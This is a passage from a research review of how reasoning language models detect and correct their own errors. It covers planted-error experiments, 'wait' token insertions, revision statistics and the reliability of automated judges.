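Reasoning models are much better at this overall, though the distilled model does worse than GPT-4 on deduction and sorting. Arithmetic, where Kou and colleagues planted their errors, is among the easiest categories for all the reasoning models here. If that also holds when the model isn't asked to look for errors, the hit rates Kou and colleagues found may be higher than they would be for other kinds of mistake.

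A model sometimes identifies a step after the real mistake as the error. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) measured this delay in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*. They generated chains of arithmetic and step-by-step solutions of linear equations, put one wrong calculation in each, and worked the remaining steps correctly from the wrong result. Then they asked Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, a small model, to find the earliest incorrect step. It named the right step in a fair share of its answers and a later step in a small share.

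Their mathematical model shows why delay matters. A solver makes repeated attempts at a problem with $n$ steps and at most $W$ options at each. After each failure it blames one step and becomes less likely to repeat it. If it finds the earliest mistake often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with $n$. If it blames only steps in the second half until it has eliminated all the wrong ones there, its chance of getting the first step right stays the same through the first $2^{n/2}$ failures. For 40 steps, that is about a million attempts. When blame can fall up to $\Delta$ steps late, their bound on the number of attempts grows by a factor of about

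$$1 + W + W^2 + \dots + W^{\Delta}$$

With three options per step, this factor is 4 for a delay of one step, 13 for two and 40 for three. Real models needn't follow the idealised updating rule, but delay is a general problem because ruling out a late step removes only one continuation of a bad beginning. The solver can still return to that beginning and try another continuation.

Delay also matters for the paired test. Kou and colleagues looked only at the first two sentences after the error, so a model that reacts five sentences later counts as having missed it. If the model then re-checks the nearest line, it may find nothing wrong there.

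*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open models that were not trained as reasoning models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. It concludes that their main weakness is failing to monitor their own work as they write. But they also had trouble repairing errors, solving fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was.

A model can also mark a line of reasoning as wrong and then go back to it. Wolf and colleagues found such loops in failed attempts at the 2025 AIME. With ordinary random sampling, the loops appeared in 48% of failures by the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and 28% of failures by the 14-billion-parameter one. An overseer who took the first objection in these traces as proof of a correction would have been wrong.

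### The same error in the user's message

Tsui put the same error in two places to try to tell whether a model doesn't know that something is wrong or knows and fails to act. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's own reply already contains "The answer is 3." In the other, the same sentence is part of the user's message. In the printed example, the model stops without comment in the first version and politely explains that the answer is 2 in the second.

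Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's text}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's text}}$$

where accuracy means reaching the right final answer. A value of 0 means that the placement makes no difference, and a value of 1 means that the model corrects the error only when it comes from the user. Fourteen open models without reasoning training averaged 64.5% on three sets of problems, which ranged from trivial questions to long mathematical solutions.

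Models also wrote more correction markers, such as "wait", "but" and "hmm", when an error was in the user's message than when the same error was in their own text. The increase was 179.5% on school mathematics problems and 73.6% on harder problems. So an absence of "wait" in a model's own text doesn't show that the model couldn't have recognised the mistake.

Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning sets, the typical example contained no correction markers. In two large sets of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170 markers per example. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76% across the three problem sets. Over 98% of those traces weren't about mathematics, while most of the test problems were, so the model may have learned more about when to object than about how to calculate.

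Models with full reasoning training had a small or even negative blind spot. R1-Distill-Llama-70B reached the right answer on the school problems 91.6% of the time when the error was in its own text and 88.9% when it was in the user's. The smaller R1-Distill-Llama-8B still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions, though only 13% on the school problems.

The comparison has a flaw that Tsui partly acknowledges. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write a reply, but when the error is at the end of the model's own reply, it comes at a point where replies normally stop. Some of the blind spot may therefore come from where replies normally end rather than from how the model treats its own claims. Tsui accepts that the design cannot separate these two explanations and limits the conclusion to "conversational role". The marker counts also have no error-free version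 for comparison, so we can't tell how many "buts" the models would have written in reply to a user who was right.

### Recovering from a bad beginning

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger disturbance than one wrong number by placing much longer passages at the start of a model's trace. The passages were of four kinds: rambling with no content, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and an attempt at the right question that reached a wrong answer. The main subjects were five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, tested on problems in mathematics, science and programming.

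They first asked the models to judge the passages. Most models recognised rambling and irrelevant reasoning as unhelpful, and larger models did better. All the models struggled to identify incorrect reasoning. The models were instructed not to solve the problem themselves, which removed the most obvious way to check the reasoning.

When the researchers put the same passages into the models' own traces, accuracy fell for every kind, and most for irrelevant reasoning, incorrect reasoning and full-length reasoning about an altered question. The result for irrelevant reasoning is the most telling, because the models could easily recognise it when asked, yet they tended to carry on with the unrelated problem. With irrelevant openings a tenth of the original length, larger models did worse than smaller ones, and this pattern persisted when the models were explicitly told to re-evaluate.

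These results show that a model can recognise a problem when asked and still fail to recover from it while writing. But they may overstate how easily reasoning models go wrong. A much weaker model wrote the incorrect passages, and the printed example ends with an assurance that its calculation can be trusted, followed by a final answer. A model continuing from there has to overturn a finished solution that has supposedly already been checked.

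von Recum and colleagues got a much more favourable result by starting from correct work. They took 600 competition problems that all nine of their models had solved, along with smaller sets of science and logic problems, and interrupted each model's own successful trace at five points between 10% and 90% of its length. The interruptions included a wrong next step, an invented fact, the start of an unrelated line of thought, a paragraph from Wikipedia and random characters. The model then continued eight times. It counted as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer, and the models met this standard almost every time under most conditions. Early interruptions did more harm. Larger models generally recovered better, the reverse of the pattern that Yang and colleagues found with short irrelevant openings.

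The two studies can both be right. A model interrupted halfway through a sound solution can return to the earlier half, and it has already solved the problem once, whereas a model that begins with someone else's mistaken solution has only the question to return to.

Some of the planted errors may also have been correct steps. A language model wrote the steps that were meant to be faulty, and the example that von Recum and colleagues print is correct. The problem asks for a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the number. The supposedly wrong step sets 500 plus the number equal to 12 less than nine times the number, which matches the problem and leads to the right answer, 64. A model that continues from this step has no error to recover from. Kou and colleagues avoid this difficulty by planting errors in arithmetic, where a wrong result is easy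 to verify.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

Planted slips resemble only some of the mistakes models make. Hegde examined wrong answers to 1,319 test questions and found that two-thirds of the wrong traces contained no false equation. In those traces, the model had chosen a mistaken plan and carried it out correctly. A detector that checked each trace against itself reached an AUROC of 0.741 overall, but when the plan was wrong, it flagged wrong traces less often than right ones. The hit rates for OLMo-3 don't measure detection of such planning errors. Researchers have begun to plant other kinds of errors, including the faulty unit conversions and skipped steps in *Fragile Thoughts* (2026).

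Planted errors should also be easier for a model to notice than its own. The model made its own mistake because the wrong step seemed likely to it, and whatever made the step seem likely may also keep it from looking suspicious afterwards. Most planted errors are steps the model would not have written. Tsui's check on natural errors gives some idea of the difference. When models saw mistakes they had left uncorrected in their own work repeated in a user's message, they caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Tsui can't say whether the models lacked the knowledge to catch the rest or failed to use it. These points suggest that the $d'$ of 1.29 is a favourable estimate of how well OLMo-3's "wait" would separate natural errors from correct steps.

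The model may also be reacting to strange text rather than to the mistake, since a wrong sum is both false and unlikely as text. Von Recum and colleagues found that several of their interruptions set off expressions of doubt, and a paragraph about American history in the middle of an algebra problem is odd without being a mathematical error. A matched clean copy removes differences of style, but it doesn't separate falsehood from surprise. To separate them, an experiment would need a third copy with a step that is unexpected but correct, such as an unusual but valid way to split up 17 × 24.

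In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, could recognise tampering with their reasoning traces. They altered half of the traces by deleting, rewording, replacing or inserting text. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance at telling which traces had changed, and with a warning they usually did only slightly better. They were better at finding irrelevant inserted steps. When told that a trace contained one, they picked it out 42.5–89.5% of the time, compared with a few per cent for a missing or reworded step.

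These edits weren't errors, and a model might become more hesitant without reporting any suspicion. Still, the results make it less likely that models recognize a subtle error as planted because it doesn't read like their own writing. They also suggest that reactions to obvious interruptions are poor evidence of error monitoring.

Napa and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models because the providers don't let outsiders write the beginning of a trace. Only the developers can run the paired test on those models. Kou and colleagues' results suggest that developers would have to repeat the test after each stage of training, because the same word in the same family of models had different hit and false-alarm rates before and after reinforcement learning.

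The paired test counts silent corrections as misses. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) cites earlier work in which models silently corrected their mistakes, and *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often answer correctly after a planted error has corrupted the trace. After RL-Zero, OLMo-3 wrote no "wait" following 26.3% of the planted errors. We can't tell from the hit rate alone how many of these errors the model overlooked and how many it corrected without comment.

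## What spontaneous revisions achieve

Planted errors test how a model handles a mistake that somebody else chose. In ordinary use, the model makes its own mistakes and revises its work without prompting. Judging these spontaneous revisions requires checking whether the answer was right before each one and whether it was right afterwards.

Backtracking is calibrated when a model is more likely to reopen its current answer if that answer is wrong, and when its changes mostly turn wrong answers into right ones. A model can meet either condition without the other. It might be equally likely to reopen right and wrong answers but correct the wrong ones whenever it reopens them, or it might reopen mainly wrong answers and replace them with other wrong answers.

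### Counting what changes

Here is an invented example. A model solves 1,000 problems, and its first answer is right 800 times and wrong 200 times. It then re-checks 600 of the right answers and 180 of the wrong ones:

| | Right after the re-check | Wrong after the re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 594 (kept) | 6 (spoiled) |
| Wrong before | 30 (repaired) | 150 (still wrong) |

The model re-checks 90% of its wrong answers and 75% of its right ones, so its doubt carries a little information about errors. It corrects 30 of the 180 wrong answers it re-checks, a repair rate $R$ of 17%, and spoils 6 of the 600 right ones, a damage rate $D$ of 1%. In the previous section, these two rates determined whether a retry was worth making. The net gain of 30 − 6 = 24 correct answers raises accuracy from 80% to 82.4%.

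Only 30 of the 780 re-checks, under 4%, turn a wrong answer into a right one, but most of the re-checks had nothing to repair. Even if the model had repaired every wrong answer it re-checked, the figure would be only 180 out of 780, or 23%. The repair and damage rates are therefore much more informative about a model than the share of its re-checks that fix something.

### After the first answer

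Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, filled in much of this table for eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 traces from each model on five mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. A language model recorded every line in each trace that stated an answer to the question, or a value one trivial step away from it. A program then marked each recorded answer right or wrong. The researchers call the text between consecutive recorded answers a reflection.

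Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

Some of that 90% is repetition. Under the instructions for recording answers, every restatement was to be included, so "Thus the area is 12" followed by "Answer: 12" would count as a reflection that confirmed the answer. Comparing each trace's first answer with its final one avoids this problem. The accuracies in the table below are averages over the five benchmarks. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the net gain as a share of the first answers that were wrong.

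| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |

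What the models wrote after their first answer took up 15–41% of their tokens and corrected, on net, between a fourteenth and a fifth of their wrong answers. The gross correction rates may be a little higher, since the net figure subtracts right answers that the models changed to wrong ones. Occasionally the models lost more right answers than they gained. On the 2024 AIME, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 53.3% to 52.1%.

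Revision helped much more on easy problems than on hard ones, which the averages don't show. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B went from 92.2% to 97.4%, correcting two-thirds of its wrong first answers. On the 2024 AIME it went from 81.7% to 82.1%, correcting only about one in fifty. This could mean that models are good at correcting slips but bad at correcting deeper mistakes, but errors in recording the answers may also explain some of the difference. Human reviewers rejected about 6% of a sample of recorded answers, and only 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers on MATH-500 were marked wrong, so many of those may have been recorded incorrectly. When Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it scored 94.4% on MATH-500, higher than the 92.2% recorded for its first answers. Averaged over all five benchmarks, stopping there lowered its score by 3.8 points, close to the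 3.5 in the table, and made the traces 30% shorter.

Most of the models also restated or re-checked their answers more on easy problems. Qwen3-8B gave an average of 6.9 answers per trace on MATH-500, compared with 4.3 and 3.7 on the two AIME papers. That is the opposite of what calibration requires, since the easy answers were much more often right. (Two of the eight models, gpt-oss-20b and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, did not follow the pattern.)

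These results don't cover corrections that a model makes before it first states an answer. If a model working out 17 × 24 corrects a slip on the way to 408, this method counts 408 as a correct first try. There could be many such corrections, because most of the tokens in these traces come before the first answer. The finding that models seldom change a stated answer for the better therefore doesn't show that they seldom correct themselves.

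### Re-checks that only agree

In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied re-checks, at any point in the trace, that only endorse what came before. They call these self-affirmation reflections and say that such re-checks typically follow correct steps.

Their own illustration shows that a model can also confirm a mistake. The problem is to count the ways to shelve three mathematics books and five English books if each subject must stay together. The model interrupts itself with "Wait, but in the first approach", calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320, and adds, "Yes, that's correct." The correct answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440, because the two blocks can be ordered in only two ways. This case belongs under "still wrong" in the four-way table.

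The researchers took solutions to 500 problems from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and had a larger model sort the reflections by whether they affirmed the previous reasoning. The sorting was 80.6% accurate on a small set that the researchers had labelled by hand. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B tended to assign "Wait" a lower probability when it opened a self-affirming reflection than when it opened another kind, although the two ranges overlapped.

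They also restarted the model at the beginning of 20 self-affirming reflections and 20 more substantial ones, trying several alternative first words each time. In the printed example of a more substantial reflection, all eight of the most likely first words led to a re-check. For the self-affirming reflections, some first words led to a re-check and others led the model to continue with the solution.

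Many needless "waits" may be accidents of sampling. A model picks each word at random, weighted by probability, so a "wait" with a probability of 20% will appear one time in five even if the model usually moves on. That probability may be a better guide than the word itself to whether something needs checking, but a reader of the trace sees only the word. Liu and colleagues found that blocking "wait" when its probability was low shortened the output of five models by 8.4–18.7% and left accuracy nearly unchanged.

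### Training on more re-checking

Training on traces full of re-checking improves models, which is odd if re-checking after an answer does so little. Kang and colleagues investigated this by varying how much re-checking the training traces contained. They selected correct traces that stated the right answer more than six times and cut each one after the first statement, after the second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that had written the trace then wrote a final answer from each cut. The researchers fine-tuned two ordinary models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on each of the six resulting training sets, which had 28 million tokens each.

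Student models trained on Qwen3-8B traces with six statements of the answer scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this difference, and later changes to the answer accounted for 0.3. With DeepSeek-R1 traces, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and later changes for 1.15.

Re-checking may, as the researchers suggest, show the student several ways to solve each problem. Or the students may have learned to correct themselves before stating an answer, which would also count as a better first answer. But in that case one would expect first answers to get longer, and they didn't. The traces were also poorly suited to teaching students how to repair a wrong answer, because the selection favoured traces in which the right answer appeared repeatedly.

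A further experiment did include repairs. For about 6,000 problems, the researchers had one trace that changed a wrong answer to a right one and one that only confirmed a right answer. They mixed the two kinds in five proportions, from all confirmation to all repair. The mix made no consistent difference to accuracy or to the chance that a student would follow a wrong answer with a right one. That chance stayed between about 4% and 6%. This fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' claim that training on recovered traces teaches recovery, although they trained only on the successful continuations.

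Reinforcement learning also seems to improve mainly the first answer. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, and later changes added 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### Changes of course and accuracy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro searched the whole trace for changes of course. They used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on mathematics, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, also on cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars aside to free one of them. At regular points in training, they sampled eight attempts at each test problem at several temperatures (the temperature sets how random the sampling is). A trace contained a "shift" if it had a phrase from a list of cues, such as "wait" or "actually", and GPT-4o judged that the model had then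 materially changed its reasoning.

Of more than a million traces, 6.31% contained a shift. For the 1.5B model, traces with a shift were correct 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for traces without one. The researchers conclude that such shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning, not a mechanism for self-correction.

The pooled figures combine three very different tasks:

| 1.5B model | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
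|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

About 83% of the shifts come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, whether or not it made a shift. If Rush Hour is excluded, accuracy would be about 28% without a shift and 15% with one, so the ratio of the two falls from more than six to less than two. On crosswords, traces with a shift did better than those without.

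The study is also weak evidence about strong reasoning models, because training improved its models only a little. The 1.5B model went from 31% to 35% on MATH-500 and from 7.7% to 10% on crosswords, and stayed near zero on Rush Hour. The shifts also weren't entirely spontaneous, because the models were instructed to try again if they found an error. The crossword instructions included the words "Wait, we need to reconsider."

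The researchers also ran DeepSeek-R1, but the results are hard to use. The paper's text gives shift rates of 0.00–0.25% on MATH-500, while its tables give about 5%. In the tables, R1 solves just over half of the problems, although Kang and colleagues measured 98.4% for a later version, which suggests that something in the set-up lowered its accuracy. The judge received at most 4,096 characters of each trace, roughly 1,000 tokens, so it would have missed much of the output of a model that writes long traces.

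A stricter test in the same paper checks for something like DeepSeek's "aha moment". A problem qualifies at a given checkpoint if earlier checkpoints nearly always failed it and seldom produced a shift, and if traces with a shift now do better than the average trace. With the 1.5B model on mathematics at the highest temperature, 92 of 16,000 combinations of problem and checkpoint qualified. Even these are doubtful, because one lucky trace among the eight attempts at a problem can be enough. In one printed example, the problem is to find a sum of absolute values of integers, but the only trace counted as correct gives −1/27, which is impossible for such a sum.

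### Hard problems produce both doubt and errors

Rush Hour is an extreme case of a confound that affects nearly all studies of this kind. Hard problems make a model both hesitate and fail, so traces with hesitation will be less accurate even if hesitation and failure are otherwise unrelated.

Another invented example shows how large the effect can be. A model attempts 1,000 easy problems and 1,000 hard ones. It solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and changing course makes no difference to its chances on either:

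| | Traces with a shift | Of which right | Traces without | Of which right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 20 | 18 | 980 | 882 |
| Hard problems | 200 | 20 | 800 | 80 |
| All problems | 220 | 38 (17%) | 1,780 | 962 (54%) |

Shifts did no harm, although the bottom row makes them look disastrous. Many "waits" can still be a fair sign that a problem is hard, which may be enough for a score that uses doubt words to measure uncertainty, but they don't show that the model found a mistake.

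The remedy is to sample the same problem many times and compare the attempts that contain a shift with those that don't. In the invented example, this makes the gap disappear. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro approximated this with a regression that gives each problem its own baseline. On mathematics, the 1.5B model's disadvantage after a shift shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3, and the 7B Qwen model's from 37.9 to 8.3. The advantage on crosswords shrank from 10.5 points to 3.3, which could be due to chance. Most of each gap was therefore due to which problems the shifts occurred in.

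The remaining 8.3 points still don't show that changing course does harm. Even on the same problem, some attempts go wrong and others don't, and a model that detects errors will change course mainly in the attempts that go wrong. Suppose a model writes "wait" after every error and never otherwise, and repairs half of the errors. Its traces with a "wait" will be right 50% of the time and its traces without one 100% of the time. Comparing only those two numbers would suggest that "wait" is harmful, even though every "wait" was justified and half of them led to a correct answer.

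Low accuracy after "wait" therefore has at least three possible explanations: the model detected real errors, it repaired them badly, or the problem was hard. Comparisons within the same problem control for difficulty. Separating the other two explanations requires knowing whether the reasoning was already wrong when "wait" appeared. The four-way table records this, and planting an error ensures that the reasoning was wrong. Measuring the effect of the revision itself would also require continuing from the same point without it.

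### Early repairs and late bursts

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, asked whether the timing of backtracking separates useful repair from floundering. They sampled 100 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, then labelled every line and gave it a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly it backtracked. The clearest results came from middling thresholds on this scale:

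| 2024 AIME, threshold 20–40 | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with any backtracking | 93.0–95.8% | 99.8–99.9% |
| Typical point of first backtrack | about 2,000 words | about 3,000 words |
| Chance that a line in the last twentieth backtracks | 4–5% | 21–25% |

The 2025 problems gave similar results. The researchers conclude that an early, isolated repair is compatible with success, while repeated backtracking late in a trace is a sign of trouble. Almost all the correct traces contained some backtracking, so its presence alone is not a bad sign.

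The first backtrack comes earlier in correct traces when measured in words, but it seems to come later as a proportion of the whole trace. The median correct trace was 5,752 words long and the median wrong one 14,898, so a first backtrack at 2,000 words comes about a third of the way through a correct trace, while one at 3,000 words comes about a fifth of the way through a wrong one. These proportions are rough because they divide one median by another.

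The same applies to what the researchers call bursts, in which several backtracks occur within 500 words. At a threshold of 20, wrong traces on the 2024 problems averaged 4.8 bursts and correct ones 1.9. But wrong traces were about two and a half times as long, so both had roughly a third of a burst per 1,000 words.

The difference at the end of the trace survives this objection, since it compares lines at the same relative position. But it may arise simply because a model that has found an answer it accepts spends its last lines writing it up, while a model that hasn't is still searching. If so, late backtracking is useful for showing that the search hasn't succeeded, but it doesn't show that the model has detected a particular error.

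Problem difficulty also confounds these comparisons, because they pool all 60 problems and the hard ones supply most of the wrong traces. With 100 traces per problem, the data would allow comparisons within the same problem. The researchers trained their predictive filters on some problems and tested them on others, which prevents a filter from memorising the test problems but not from using signs that a problem is hard.

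A length limit did about as well as the more elaborate filters. On the 2024 problems, discarding traces longer than 12,000 words raised accuracy among the rest from 73.2% to 80.6% and removed 29.9% of traces. A filter based on bursts reached 77.8% and removed 47.4%. In statistical tests, bursts added some information beyond simple counts of backtracking. The filters did far better than a length limit when they had to be applied early, after 2,000 or 5,000 words, mainly because few traces are finished by then.

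A single backtrack is very weak evidence of whether the final answer is right. On the 2024 problems, 52–55% of the lines with high backtracking scores came from wrong traces. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compare this with the 26.8% of traces that were wrong. But wrong traces are much longer and, by a rough calculation, contain nearly half of all the words, so a random stretch of text would be almost as likely to come from a wrong trace as a high-scoring line is.

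The general pattern held across three models and four sets of problems. Wrong traces were longer and contained more bursts than correct ones in every combination, though the difference was small on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with shorter traces.

### Who decides what counts as a revision

All these studies rely on a language model to label the traces, and a mistake in labelling can reverse a result. Kou and colleagues found such a case when they audited 60 sentences from OLMo-3, some from the base model and some from the end of its RL-Zero run. A panel of ten annotators with PhD-level training discussed the sentences, without knowing which version had written them, and agreed on which were revisions. Two automated judges labelled the same sentences. The researchers then weighted the results to estimate how often each version of the model revises:

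| | Base model | After RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| First automated judge | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second automated judge | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Revisions became about twelve times as common during training by the panel's count, but half as common by the first judge's. The two counts agree for the trained model, so the opposite trends come entirely from revisions that the first judge counted in the base model's text and the panel did not.

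Kappa, the usual check on a judge, would hardly have revealed this. It measures agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first judge's kappa with the panel was 0.64 and the second's was 0.71. Kappa combines the sentences from both versions of the model, so it doesn't show whether the errors are mainly in sentences from one version.

The audit uses a weighted sample of only 60 sentences, so a few questionable labels can change the percentages a lot. The panel also agreed on its labels through discussion, so we don't know how often the annotators would have agreed independently. Kou and colleagues treat the audit as descriptive and base their main conclusions on word counts and planted errors, which don't need a judge.

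The risk is greatest for claims about change over time. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report that shifts did not become more frequent with training, but this conclusion depends on GPT-4o labelling traces equally well at every checkpoint. They tried five versions of the judge's instructions and got mostly the same labels, but labels from one model can share the same bias across all five versions. They also compared GPT-4o with human volunteers on 20 traces. It matched the majority on 18, but pairs of volunteers agreed with each other only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.42. When people disagree this much about what counts as a change of course, matching the majority on 20 traces is weak evidence that the judge's labels are accurate.

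In *The Shape of Overthinking*, each model labelled its own traces, with no human standard for comparison. Qwen3.5-9B gave almost no scores in the middle of the scale, so a threshold of 50 doesn't mean the same thing for it as for the other models.

Kang and colleagues had their labelling model identify lines that state an answer, which is easier than identifying revisions, and a program can then mark each answer. Their human reviewers accepted 94% of 426 recorded answers. This accuracy is good enough for comparing first and final answers over thousands of traces, but less so where only a few per cent of the first answers are wrong.

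## Inserting and removing the words

When a model writes "wait" and then re-checks its work, the word may have caused the re-check, or something else may have caused both. Researchers can test the word's effect by adding a hesitation marker where the model didn't write one, or by stopping the model from writing any, and comparing what the model does next.

Suppose a trace has correctly reached 17 × 24 = 408 and an experimenter inserts "Wait," before the model continues. If the word works as a prompt, the model should re-check the product more often than it would after a neutral word. If the word is only a habit or a report, inserting it should change little.

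Removal is harder to interpret. If "wait" prompts the model to re-check its work, blocking the word should reduce re-checking. Blocking it should have no effect if the word is only a habit or only a report of an error, just as disconnecting a warning light doesn't change how the engine runs. A model that solves problems equally well without "wait" may therefore have been using the word to report real errors or writing it out of habit.

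### Adding "wait" after a correct step

Kou and colleagues ran the insertion test on OLMo-3. They took 300 unfinished solutions and cut each one after a correct step, at a point where the model had originally continued without revising. They then inserted a word, or nothing, and let the model continue four times. A language model judged, without seeing the inserted word, whether the next three sentences revised the step.

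| Inserted after a correct step | Base model revises | Model after RL-Zero revises |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| "Next," | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| "Okay," | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| "Hmm," | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| "Wait," | 11.7% | 20.8% |
| "Hold on," | 13.3% | 21.3% |

Inserting "Wait," after correct steps made a revision more than twice as likely as inserting "Next," did in the base model, and almost four times as likely after RL-Zero. The steps had no errors to notice, so the word itself prompted the extra revisions. "Hold on," worked just as well, which suggests that the effect comes from expressing doubt rather than from the particular word.

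In the trained model, about 250 continuations revised the step after "Wait,", but apparently only about four replaced the correct value with a wrong one. The rest presumably denied something and then reaffirmed it, or worked the step out again. The judge found no revision in the other four-fifths of cases.

The size of the effect is unsettled because it depends on the judge. When a human panel labelled 40 of the continuations, the judge caught only 26.8% of the revisions the panel saw and wrongly flagged 6.1% of the other continuations. If those error rates held throughout, the trained model's true revision rate would be about 71% after "Wait," and zero after "Next,". A second judge's labels gave a smaller effect, with a gap of 6.2 percentage points between the two words instead of 15.3.

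Kou and colleagues had planned to use a program that detects changed values instead of judges. The program found no difference between "Wait," and "Next,", but it was unreliable because another language model confirmed only 5 of 50 changes it had flagged. Kou and colleagues call the whole test inconclusive. Both judges found more revisions after "Wait,", so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. In a repeat with new solutions from the base model, both also found that the gap more than doubled over RL-Zero, from 12.0 to 26.3 points by the first judge and from 5.0 to 12.8 by the second. In the branch of OLMo-3 that had fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning barely changed the gap (8.4 points before, 9.1 after).

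A model can respond to "wait" even if it doesn't use the word itself. The base version of Qwen2.5-32B never wrote "wait" in Kou and colleagues' samples, yet inserting it raised the rate of judged revisions by 36.2 points compared with inserting "Next,". The model had presumably learned from ordinary text that "wait" tends to precede a correction or second thought. If so, the word could prompt revisions before any training on reasoning traces, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen that existing response.

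Where the word appears probably matters too. When the trained OLMo-3 wrote "wait" on its own, a revision followed within two sentences about 42% of the time, twice the rate after an inserted "Wait,". Some of this difference probably comes from real errors, since natural "waits" often followed one and the inserted ones never did. But the two figures come from different labelling procedures, and the human audits gave little reason to treat either figure as precise.

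### Adding "wait" after a mistake

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI tested 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open models, on six sets of problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. Each problem came with a flawed solution or a misleading passage, usually followed by the word "Wait,".

The models often revised their answers after "Wait," was inserted. One checkpoint, which had seen less than 5% of its eventual training data, continued with "we forgot the cow!" and changed its answer. In another case, a program swapped two words, and the model had to find an input that would produce a given output. A 32-billion-parameter checkpoint first answered with the output itself, but after "Wait," it wrote "I think I got it wrong" and put the words in the right order.

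*s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) introduced budget forcing, a technique in which software adds "Wait" when a model is about to stop reasoning, so that it continues. This helped establish the idea that a single word could make a model reason for longer, but the technique shows the model an expression of doubt and gives it more room to work at the same time.

To find out what "Wait," contributed, Shah and colleagues compared it with two alternatives on a set of school mathematics problems. In one, they added nothing after the flawed solution. In the other, they added "Wait, I made a mistake", which gives the error away. They found that accuracy after a plain "Wait," followed a simple formula:

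$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e \times \text{acc}_{\text{told}} + (1-e) \times \text{acc}_{\text{silent}}$$

Here $e$ is how often the model explicitly acknowledges a mistake after "Wait,". $\text{acc}_{\text{told}}$ is its accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and $\text{acc}_{\text{silent}}$ is how often it reaches the right answer without mentioning a mistake when nothing is added.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model acknowledges a mistake 40% of the time after "Wait," is added. It gets 60% right when told about the mistake and 20% right when nothing is added. Its accuracy after "Wait," would be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%. If further pretraining raised the acknowledgement rate to 70% and changed nothing else, accuracy would rise to 48%. The word helps only when the model responds by admitting an error. Otherwise, the model does about as well as it would with nothing added.

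Shah and colleagues conclude that explicit reflection causes the improvement. Their experiment does show that adding "Wait," improves accuracy, since they controlled whether the word was there. The evidence that acknowledging a mistake improves accuracy is weaker, because the models determined when an acknowledgement appeared. Models may acknowledge mistakes mainly on problems they can solve anyway, although the close match with the "I made a mistake" condition makes that less likely to be the full explanation.

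A larger gap is that every solution in the experiment led to a wrong answer. Admitting an error after "Wait," was therefore always appropriate, and a model that did so every time it saw the word would have seemed to detect every error. Kou and colleagues' results suggest that models sometimes revise correct steps when prompted, so some of the admissions may have been caused more by "Wait," than by the mistake.

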